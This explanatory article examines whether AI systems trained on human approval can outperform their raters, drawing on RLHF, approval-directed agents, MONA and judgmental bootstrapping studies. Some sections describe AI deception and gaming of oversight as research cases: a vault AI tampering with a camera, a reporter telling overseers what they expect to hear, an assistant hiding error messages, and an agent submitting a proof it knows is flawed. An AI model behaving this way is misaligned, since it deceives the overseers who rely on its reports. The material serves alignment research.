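# Can systems trained to predict human approval exceed the approver's competence?

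## What it means to train on approval, and to exceed the approver

Training on approval means adjusting an AI system so that its outputs earn high ratings from an *approver* (or *overseer*), which may be one person, a team of contractors or a model that stands in for them. Developers use approval when nobody can write down a rule for success. A few lines of code can check whether a chess game ended in checkmate, but not whether a summary is fair or a reply is helpful, so people read the outputs and say which they prefer.

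But approvers make mistakes, so their ratings can differ from an output's *ground truth*, meaning its correctness or real value regardless of what the approver thinks. Can a system trained to please a fallible approver become better at the task than the approver? The answer depends heavily on what "better than the approver" means, and a simple imaginary agent is the easiest place to start.

### The approval-directed agent

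Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the *approval-directed agent* in 2014. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a human, Hugh, who oversees an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would look for moves that Hugh would rate highly on reflection, rather than for winning moves as a goal-directed program does.

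In one version of the proposal, Arthur predicts how good Hugh would say the action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Because Hugh doesn't actually have to give this rating, Christiano can also assume that he has powerful computers, many assistants or the benefit of hindsight.

The scale of the ratings matters because Arthur is usually unsure how Hugh would rate an action. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh avoids this by giving a very bad rating to driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty to needless caution. The ratings therefore have to reflect how much better one action is than another,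 which a ranking alone does not show.

A recent formal version comes from Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Their agent, in state $s$, picks the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

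where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The estimate must not depend on observing what the action led to. All the deliberate foresight in the training signal is therefore the overseer's.

### How RLHF approximates Arthur

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a practical method related to this idea. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built it for simulated robots and Atari games as a loop of three processes. The agent acts, and a learning algorithm trains it to earn higher predicted reward. People watch pairs of short clips of its behavior and say which clip in each pair they prefer. A neural network, the *approval predictor* or *reward model*, learns to predict those preferences and supplies the rewards for the next round.

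Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, which gave a comparison for every pair. The approval predictor learned a score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, using the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

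$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are each predicted to win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other is predicted to win 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher is predicted to win 95% of the time. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions.

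In the last stage, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The predictor scored the responses, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more likely. These scores correspond to Hugh's hypothetical rating, since a limited number of real judgments was used to predict many more.

RLHF does not simply take the top-scoring response, however. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard objective as expected predicted reward minus a penalty,

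$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their outputs have drifted. A large $\tau$ keeps the system near its starting point, and a small one lets it chase the score. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, starts from the same objective and trains on the comparisons without fitting a separate predictor. Developers also tend to repeat the whole cycle with fresh comparisons, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

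The biggest difference from Arthur is the quality of the rating. Christiano's Hugh considers each action at length, whereas the contractors in the 2017 experiments saw clips one or two seconds long and spent three to five seconds on an average comparison. A system trained this way learns what people prefer at a glance, which may be good enough for a simulated walking robot but surely isn't for a legal contract.

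Two variants change the source of the reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the ratings. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a check, such as whether an answer matches the correct one, a test passes or a proof is valid.

### What "competence" can mean

Christiano put the limit on approval-directed decisions at the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. But "Hugh's ability" could refer to at least three different abilities.

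*Doing competence* is how well the approver performs the task. *Judging competence* is how well the approver tells good performances from bad ones. *Aided judgment* is what the approver would conclude with more time and help. The three can differ widely. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback from people who could recognize a backflip but could not have worked the robot's joints themselves.

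*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares the gap between doing and judging to the gap in computer science between solving a problem and checking its solution. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains problems whose solutions it can check quickly. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to fill in but only a moment to check. The paper also describes a harder case, in which the answer has a flaw too subtle for the human to notice alone. The human then needs someone to point out the flaw, and possibly someone else to say whether the objection is sound.

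Training methods differ in what they require of the user. In another essay on Arbital, Christiano compares approval-directed agents with imitation learners, which take the action the user would tell them to take. An imitation learner depends on the user to come up with the action, while an approval-directed agent needs only a user who would favor the action once it is proposed.

The same divide appears in the ways Farquhar and colleagues suggest for producing an approval signal. In the most cautious one, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally, which limits the agent to the overseer's competence at doing the task. In a looser version, the overseer predicts how useful the action is, assuming the agent will carry on from there. Farquhar and colleagues expect this version to be the right choice more often, because evaluating a plan is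 easier than generating and executing it. An overseer can also hand the prediction to a research team or a prediction market. The agent can then use any strategy those helpers understand, but the overseer has to trust them.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses aided judgment as its standard. The feedback should be as good as a human could give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. No real person meets that description. Methods that try to approach it use the AI itself to reveal its reasons.

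Whether a system can exceed the approver depends on which ability is meant. To exceed what the approver can *do*, a system need only have a task that is easier to judge than to perform, or an approver who is erratic. Exceeding what the approver can *recognize* is much harder, because an improvement the approver cannot see does not raise the ratings. To exceed the approver's aided judgment, a system would have to find good actions that the approver would still reject after every explanation.

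The word "approver" also needs care because it often refers to a group. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and to save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. The approval predictor therefore fits a blend of judgments from people who differ in expertise, attention and values. A system could easily outperform a typical member of the group and still do no better than its best member or its pooled verdict. A claim that a model has "surpassed its human raters" is unclear unless it specifies which of these the model surpassed. It also needs a measure other than the raters' own preferences. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, which is strong evidence that training raised approval but doesn't show how either model compares with the contractors.

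### What a rating contains

Suppose approver $j$ rates action $a$. The rating splits into three parts:

$$\text{rating}_j(a) = v(a) + b(a) + \varepsilon_j(a).$$

Here $v(a)$ is the action's true value, and $b(a)$ is *systematic error*, a mistake the approvers make consistently about this action. The term $\varepsilon_j(a)$ is *random error*, which varies from one rating to the next and averages zero. It has causes such as a lapse of attention, a misread line or a bad mood.

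Only random error shrinks as ratings accumulate. If single ratings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 100 independent ratings has a standard deviation of 0.02. A predictor trained to match many ratings learns what they have in common, which is $v(a)+b(a)$. It cannot tell the two terms apart from the ratings alone, because a consistent mistake changes the ratings in the same way as a real difference in quality. Irving and his coauthors remark that supervised learning cannot go beyond its training data except by removing unsystematic errors. Researchers studying *weak-to-strong generalization* train a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels to see whether the stronger model's own knowledge can also remove some systematic error.

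The averaging works even if no one rates the same thing twice. When most comparisons have only one label, as at OpenAI, random errors cancel across thousands of similar cases as the network fits them all at once. Christiano, Leike and colleagues included random error in their model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the better clip is.

Pooling ratings from different people turns some systematic error into random error. If one contractor overrates bullet points and another underrates them, each is consistently wrong, but their errors partly cancel across the pool. The errors they share remain. Agreement rates cannot reveal these shared errors, since two raters who both overrate long answers will agree with each other.

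Shared errors often come from the setup. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that the contractors therefore favored hedged responses and that the approval predictor learned this preference. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied with a list of unpredictable factors, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. With more ratings under the same instructions, the predictor would have learned the same preference more precisely. Shah and colleagues suggest two other possible shared errors, which are preferring longer answers and preferring answers that match the rater's own views.

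All this assumes that $v(a)$ exists. The idea of exceeding the approver makes the most sense where the approver can be wrong about a fact, such as whether a proof is valid or a medical dose is correct. For a poem, much of what looks like error may be a difference in taste. Liu and colleagues ask whether training should then aim at the average person's preference, a subgroup's or each individual's.

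### A worked example

The table lists three possible actions, with invented numbers. The last column shows how often an approver would choose each one if they acted alone and on a single impression each time.

| Action | True value | Average rating | Systematic error | Approver's own choices per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 60 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 30 |

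The approver underrates A, overrates C and is nearly right about B. Random error makes the approver's choices waver, and their average true value is

$$0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.60 \times 0.60 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.49.$$

An agent that maximizes predicted approval works from the average ratings, so it picks B every time and earns 0.60. It has no insight the approver lacks, but it beats the approver at the task by choosing more consistently. It never reaches 0.70, because the approver consistently underrates A and more ratings would not correct that error. The agent does no better than a panel that pooled its ratings before acting, since the panel would also choose B.

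RLHF falls in between because it penalizes drift from the starting model. In this example, the starting model imitates the approver's own choices (10, 60 and 30 in 100), the average ratings serve as the reward, and $\tau = 0.1$. The best policy under the objective above multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. It chooses A about 2% of the time, B 86% and C 13%, for a mean true value of about 0.55. Relaxing the penalty moves this mean toward 0.60 but not beyond it.

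The gain depends on which options the systematic error affects. If C's average rating rose from 0.50 to 0.65, the agent would pick C every time and earn 0.20, doing worse than an approver who wavers and sometimes picks A or B. If instead an assistant improved the approvers' judgment by pointing out a merit in A that they had missed, and A's average rating rose from 0.40 to 0.65 while the others stayed the same, the agent would switch to A and earn 0.70.

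## The view that the approver's judgment is a ceiling

The agent in the worked example never learned to choose A, the best action, because its approvers underrated A. Some researchers think this limit applies generally to systems trained on approval. In their view, the approver's ratings can bring a system up to the approver's standard but not above it.

Christiano stated an early version of the claim when he wrote that approval-directed decisions are limited by "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability", where Arthur is the system and Hugh is the approver. His essay, published on Arbital, explains that Arthur acts only when a decision looks good to both of them. If Arthur is far more capable than Hugh and can predict his ratings perfectly, the minimum is Hugh's ability, and Arthur does what Hugh would have told him to do. Arthur has no reason to use a better plan if Hugh would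 reject it. Christiano calls this waste of intelligence a serious problem, though one that trial and error could fix.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a similar claim about language models. They object to what they call human prejudgment, in which an expert judges an action before anyone sees its consequences. They write that relying on prejudgment usually creates an "impenetrable ceiling", since the agent can't discover strategies that the rater undervalues. For example, a cook who judges a cake by reading its recipe is prejudging it, while a person who eats a slice is reporting a consequence.

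Their evidence is mostly historical. They suggest that a system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. Raters from those periods would presumably have given more modern answers lower ratings.

The worry has grown as AI outputs have become longer and harder to check. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human judge as "fast becoming the weak link", partly because people judging under time pressure make errors that the system then learns in training.

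### The argument step by step

The argument for a ceiling needs six premises:

1. Training rewards the system for its predicted rating and for nothing else.
2. The predictions are accurate, so they include the approver's consistent mistakes.
3. The approver rates finished actions, not the steps that led to them.
4. The approver has limited time and only their own knowledge.
5. The approver rates an action before anyone sees its consequences.
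6. The approver's ability stays the same while the system's ability grows.

If all six hold, training will not teach the system to prefer an action the approver underrates over one the approver rates higher, even if the underrated action is better and the system can find it.

How much can this cost? Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest true value and $\hat a$ the one with the highest average rating. Each average rating is $v(a)+b(a)$, true value plus systematic error, and $\hat a$ has at least as high a rating as $a^*$. Rearranging gives

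$$v(a^*) - v(\hat a) \le b(\hat a) - b(a^*).$$

The system therefore loses no more than the difference between the approver's errors on the two actions. In the worked example, the agent chose B over A and lost 0.10, well within the limit of $0.02-(-0.30)=0.32$. An approver who overrates every action by the same amount causes no loss, because only the comparison between actions matters. "Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word because it suggests one fixed height, while the limit depends on which options are available and how differently the approver misjudges them.

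Replacing the human rater with a model doesn't remove the limit if the model learned its standards from people. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, distinguish how a system produces a score from where it gets its criteria. An approval predictor can score outputs that nobody reads, but its criteria still come from human judgments. They describe five levels of decreasing human supervision and place reusable evaluators of this kind just one level above people judging each output.

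*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) puts the argument in terms of information theory. It models the rater as a communication channel with limited capacity that turns what people want into feedback. If the rater loses some of the information, no processing can recover it from the feedback alone. But a language model has usually been trained on a great deal of human writing before anyone rates its outputs, and that writing contains plenty of information about what people want and how the world works.

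### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training might not produce a system that gives the right answer when its approver is mistaken, even if the system knows better.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. Its AI predicts what the camera would show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted footage, a model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI searches for a sequence whose footage the model rates highly. Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and still produce perfect footage. Yet the AI's internal calculations must reflect the tampering, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera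 would show.

The natural remedy is to ask the AI, so the developers add a component called the reporter, which draws on the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple cases, where people can be confident of the answer, and hope it will also be honest in complicated ones.

Two different reporters could pass this training. A *direct translator* reports what the AI has worked out about the vault, in human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions. In simple cases the two answers are the same. They differ when the AI does something that deceives people, because the simulator then reports that the diamond is safe even though the AI has worked out that it isn't.

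If the people who label the training cases ever make mistakes, training that rewards agreement with their labels will favor the simulator over the translator. Suppose they label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong because a reflection fools everyone in the same way. A perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, but a perfect translator matches only 980 because it answers those 20 cases correctly. Making the system more intelligent doesn't help, because a more capable system can also model the labelers more exactly.

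The human simulator is a worst-case thought experiment. Christiano and colleagues use a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" only has to describe a possible situation where it fails. When the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters score equally well, and they say it is not obvious which one training would find. The thought experiment therefore shows that ratings don't force a system to tell the truth, but not how often real systems learn to copy their raters' errors.

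### When the approver sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned a related idea into a theorem about RLHF. Their human sees only part of what an AI does, such as a log file, and guesses the rest. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and let $o(s)$ be the part the human sees. The human's beliefs $B$ assign a probability to each sequence that might lie behind those observations. Ratings then reflect the value the human expects,

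$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\,[G(s')].$$

With unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the behavior with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, meaning the one that looks best to the human. If the human saw everything, the same comparisons would reveal the true value of every sequence, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behavior is selected. This holds even though the human in the model sometimes picks the worse option at random. The problem therefore comes from what the human can't see, and neither more data nor more consistent raters would fix it.

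One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. When the log doesn't mention a package, the human thinks the assistant either hid a failed installation or never tried to install the package. If the human thinks hiding is unlikely, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its errors. In a second example, a human who is too suspicious might assume that the assistant had skipped the job, so the assistant fills the log with detail that the human would prefer not to read.

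Lang and colleagues also found a partial solution. They gave the learner an exact account of what the human believes after seeing each log, so it could allow for the human's blind spots when interpreting the ratings. This learner found the best behavior in three of four small simulated tests, although the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. Standard RLHF didn't find it in any of them. In the fourth test, the ratings were consistent with more than one set of human values, so the learner couldn't tell which was right.

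The result weakens the premise that a system has to inherit its approver's mistakes, because a learner can correct a mistake if it knows how the approver came to make it. But the humans in these tests were simulated, and their beliefs were known exactly. Nobody has a comparable account of how a real contractor makes mistakes when skimming thousands of lines of log, and the account would differ between contractors.

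### What a system can do and what its training rewards

The ceiling argument is about which actions training rewards, though it's easily mistaken for the false claim that a system can't become more intelligent than its approver.

GPTs are language models that OpenAI trains to predict the next word of a text. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a writer and researcher on AI risk, disputes the assumption that such a model can become only as intelligent as the people who wrote the text. He argues that predicting a writer can be harder than being one. For example, a web page might list the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next.

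An actress can know someone well enough to predict their errors and play them on stage without being prone to those errors herself. Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs are learning to predict human errors, which is a different task from imitating them.

Reviewers on the page where the essay appeared mostly accepted that the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. Several doubted that much else follows, because even if a perfect score requires superhuman ability, one can infer little from this about how close a real model with limited computing power will get. One reviewer added that by 2024 the question had lost much of its practical importance, because developers were also using methods such as RLHF rather than training models on human text alone.

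This extra ability doesn't help by itself if approval still decides what the system does. Suppose Arthur sees a subtle flaw in a proof and also sees that Hugh will miss it. Arthur's better understanding lets him correctly predict that Hugh will give the flawed proof full marks. If that is the highest rating available, Arthur submits the proof. In Christiano's formula, better prediction raises Arthur's term in the minimum but leaves Hugh's unchanged.

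The ability can still show up in the system's behavior in two ways. A capable system can propose options that the approver would never have thought of but can recognize as good. It can also keep useful knowledge that the approver neither rewards nor punishes. RLHF multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, so two responses with equal ratings keep the same relative odds. Suppose a model starts out giving the correct answer to a hard question 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%. If the approver can't tell the answers apart and rates them equally, the trained model is still right 90% of the time, while the approver would be guessing.

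If the approver mistakenly rates the wrong answer 0.3 higher, then with $\tau = 0.1$ that answer's odds go up by a factor of about 20, and the model is right only 31% of the time. An ignorant approver can therefore do much less damage than a confidently wrong one. The model can exceed an ignorant approver's competence because RLHF rewards predicted approval but also penalizes drifting from the starting model.

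### Christiano's exceptions

Christiano did not think that being limited to the lesser of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities was a reason to give up on approval. He asked why Hugh would want an agent like Arthur, and his first answer was that it saves labor. Arthur needs only to predict Hugh's ratings, so Hugh can oversee many agents at once with little effort. Saving labor doesn't improve any single decision, but his other answers describe ways to do that, and each denies a premise of the ceiling argument.

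| What Christiano allows | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| Hugh thinks about each decision for a very long time | The approver's time is limited |
| Hugh rates small internal steps | The approver rates only finished actions |
| Hugh has powerful computers and many assistants | The approver has only their own knowledge |
| Hugh has the benefit of hindsight | The approver rates before seeing consequences |
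| One approval-directed system helps to oversee the next | The approver's ability stays the same |

More thinking time is the simplest of these, but Christiano worries that someone who reflects for a very long time might end up with different priorities or become convinced that they live in a simulation. He prefers a few hours of thought under ordinary conditions, which is also much easier to predict.

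Rating internal steps is a more radical change. In chess, Hugh could rate Arthur's decisions about which lines of play to explore and leave the final move to the resulting search. If Arthur makes billions of these small decisions each second, each guided by Hugh's hypothetical ratings, the system can be much smarter than Hugh. Christiano accepts that the system may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and considers this an advantage. The approach assumes that Hugh knows what a good step looks like, and that good steps add up to a good decision. The second assumption is reasonable for exploring chess positions but much less certain for tasks such as writing economic policy.

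Assistants can tell Hugh things he doesn't know, and amplification starts from this. The SmartVault's owners need this kind of help because the AI has information about the camera that they lack.

Judging with hindsight avoids the prejudgment that Silver and Sutton object to. Their own proposal lets people report results, such as whether a cake tasted good or a headache went away. An approver who has seen the results can reward a strategy that works without understanding why it works, but can also reward one that only appears to work. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues exclude hindsight from their method. They describe a range of ways to produce approval. At one extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish the task and rates the outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning and offers none of the protection that approval was meant to provide.

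In Christiano's last exception, the overseer improves along with the agent. Arthur might advise Hugh, help him design a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor himself. Hugh then no longer has to judge the successor's work, but he does have to approve of the move to a stronger overseer and recognize which changes are improvements. The process therefore depends heavily on a few early judgments, because an error in one could affect every later system.

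In all five cases, the approver still decides what counts as good. Each case changes how much the approver knows when deciding, or which decisions the approver has to make. Christiano was "cautiously optimistic" that such changes would be enough to make approval-directed agents generally as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer.

### A limit on judging

Even with none of these exceptions, the argument limits a system only to what its approver can judge. It doesn't limit the system to what the approver can do. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for their own method. Suppose an expert follows a strategy $\pi$, and the approval for each action equals the value the expert would expect to achieve by taking over afterwards. An agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus approval then satisfies

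$$V_{\text{agent}}(s) \ge V_{\pi}(s)$$

in every situation $s$, where $V$ is the total reward that each can expect from there on. The expert's own choice is always one of the options, so the agent never picks anything worse by the expert's reckoning, and any improvements add up over the course of the task.

Suppose a task has two decisions, each worth 1 point if made correctly and 0 otherwise. An expert who gets each one right 70% of the time averages 1.4 points, and so does a perfect imitation of the expert. But if the expert can accurately rate the options when shown them, an agent trained on those ratings makes both decisions correctly and scores 2. The proof requires accurate approval, so it doesn't apply where the expert consistently misjudges an option.

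A high ceiling doesn't guarantee good performance either, since Arthur's ability matters as well as Hugh's. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera. With ideal approval, the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With a learned approval predictor instead, the best agent did so 11.9% of the time, although it never cheated. Heath attributes the shortfall to insufficient training. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it is weak evidence about how good a learned approver could be.

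Where the approver's judgment is the limit, some good strategies stay out of reach. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that their method could have produced "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They are willing to give up such moves in future systems with strongly superhuman abilities, because a strategy that no overseer understands may also be harmful. They did not recommend giving them up in the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

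## The view that a learner can filter out the approver's mistakes

An agent trained on approval can outperform an erratic approver by being more consistent, as the worked example showed with invented numbers. Psychologists measured the same gain with real experts decades before RLHF existed. In *judgmental bootstrapping*, a researcher fits a simple formula to an expert's past judgments and then uses the formula in place of the expert. The researcher doesn't use correct answers to fit the formula, so its accuracy must come from the expert's judgments or from the form of the formula.

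### A formula for each clinician

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg analyzed judgments that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each clinician saw 11 scores from a personality questionnaire for each of 861 psychiatric patients, and rated every patient from least to most psychotic. For each clinician, Goldberg used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that clinician's ratings. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, but he did not use the diagnoses to fit the weights.

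Goldberg then compared clinicians and formulas by their *validity*, the correlation between a set of ratings and the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical clinician reached 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 had higher validity than the clinician they came from, and the other four fell short by about 0.01 at most. Formulas fitted to only a tenth of the patients and tested on the rest still had higher validity than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons.

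According to Goldberg, a formula that copies a clinician's ratings can be more accurate than the clinician because the clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue or distraction may lead the same person to rate the same profile differently on Monday and on Friday, and this variation can only lower accuracy. The formula always gives identical profiles the same rating.

### The lens model equation

A formula also discards any good judgment that a weighted sum can't express, so it doesn't have to come out ahead. The *lens model equation* shows when it does. The equation treats the clinician's ratings and the true diagnoses as two separate functions of the same cues, here the 11 scores, and splits the clinician's validity $r_a$ into two parts:

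$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

The table explains the terms and gives Goldberg's values for the typical clinician and for the average of all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient.

| Term | Meaning | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_a$ | Validity of the ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| $R_e$ | How well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses | 0.46 | 0.46 |
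| $R_s$ | How well a linear formula predicts the ratings | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| $G$ | Correlation between the predictions of those two formulas | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| $C$ | Correlation between what the two formulas miss | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The first part of the equation is the accuracy a clinician gets from weighting the scores sensibly. The second part is the accuracy from anything else, such as noticing that two scores mean something different together.

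Now replace the clinician with the formula. A linear formula predicts its own output perfectly, so $R_s$ becomes 1 and the second part disappears. The formula's validity is therefore $r_m = G\,R_e$. Subtracting the clinician's validity gives

$$r_m - r_a = G\,R_e\,(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2},$$

and the formula wins whenever the first term is larger than the second. The first term is what clinicians lose by straying from their own weights, and the second is what they gain when they stray for a good reason.

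For the typical clinician, the loss is $0.68 \times 0.46 \times 0.23 = 0.072$ and the gain is $0.08 \times 0.89 \times 0.64 = 0.046$. The difference of 0.026 is close to the 0.028 that Goldberg reports. (The two differ slightly because his terms are rounded averages over 29 people.)

$R_s$ is often called the judge's consistency, but a clinician can have a low $R_s$ because of random error or because they use a nonlinear rule, even if they apply it faithfully. The formula drops both, so it can also remove a systematic error that doesn't fit a weighted sum. Goldberg cites a laboratory experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which one person learned to estimate values that followed a complicated, nonlinear rule. His estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values, and a linear formula fitted to his estimates reached 0.89.

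### When averaging has already removed the noise

The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings had a validity of 0.35, higher than the typical clinician's formula, but a formula fitted to that average had a validity of 0.33. Averaging had already canceled most of the errors that differed from person to person, which is why $R_s$ rose to 0.89. The formula then had little noise left to remove, and it discarded some useful judgment that the clinicians shared. In the equation, the average's departures from the formula lower its validity by only $0.72 \times 0.46 \times 0.11 = 0.036$ and raise it by $0.13 \times 0.89 \times 0.45 = 0.052$.

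Neither method brought the ratings near the 0.46 that the best linear formula reached with the same 11 scores. The clinicians as a group gave some scores the wrong weight, and a formula that copies their weights repeats the mistake. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's earlier warning that a simulation of the judges will also go wrong if the judges share misconceptions about the information. These shared misconceptions are the $b(a)$ term in the earlier decomposition of a rating.

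The best of the 29 formulas reached 0.43, but Goldberg found no reliable way to tell, without the diagnoses, which clinician to copy. Clinicians with a high $R_s$ were no more accurate than the others, and a clinician who disagreed with the group tended to have a formula either much better or much worse than the group's. A developer who judges raters by their consistency or their agreement with colleagues may face the same problem.

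### How often the formula wins

Later reviews found that Goldberg's result was typical. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. The judges' validity averaged 0.55, and the estimated validity of their formulas averaged 0.64. The formulas' advantage was larger when the outcome was predictable, when the judges were inconsistent and when they had little expertise or opportunity to learn.

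Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, included only tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded those in which judges received feedback. Across 52 tasks and 1,110 formulas, the average gain in validity was 0.07. They count 42 tasks as successes, but the gains they list are positive for only 35 tasks, zero for six and negative for 11. The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, as expected if experts make less random error. However, in a second analysis of a smaller set of tasks, corrected for measurement error and other artifacts, the overall gain was 0.23 and experts benefited more than novices, so the size of the benefit to experts is uncertain.

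Some judges did as well as their formulas or better. Clinicians who estimated patients' IQs from Rorschach inkblot tests beat their formulas by 0.14 and 0.17 in two comparisons, and students on the same task beat theirs by 0.19. Agency managers who predicted which life insurance salesmen would succeed beat their formulas by 0.08. In four weather forecasting tasks there was no difference. Under the lens model equation, judges who beat their formulas must gain more from judgment that the formula can't express than they lose through inconsistency.

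### How much of the gain comes from the judge?

The psychologist Robyn Dawes at first explained bootstrapping much as Goldberg did. He thought that experts follow valid principles, but poorly, and that the formula extracts those principles. A year later, in Dawes (1972), *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, he wrote "I was wrong." At his request, an assistant had built 10,000 formulas for each task. The weights were random, but each effect kept its direction, so a higher test score always counted in a student's favor.

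Dawes (1979) compares five data sets in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. All the figures are correlations with the true outcome.

| Task | Judge | Formula fitted to judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
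| Graduate students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty's later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did better than the weights taken from judges in three of the five tasks, and equal weights did better in all five. Dawes explains that linear formulas produce similar predictions with almost any weights in the right direction. For example, if $x$ and $y$ are unrelated cues with the same spread, $x+2y$ and $2x+y$ still correlate at 0.80, even though they give double weight to different cues.

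The bootstrapping formula removed the judge's random error, but much of its success came from the researcher's assumption that the answer is roughly a weighted sum of the cues. The judge mainly contributed knowledge of which cues matter and in which direction. Dawes describes doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the actual survival times could predict this from the recorded features. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a gain of −0.01 for a formula fitted instead to pathologists' severity ratings of 193 biopsies. The doctors knew which features to look for, but a learner trained only on their overall ratings could not have recovered that knowledge.

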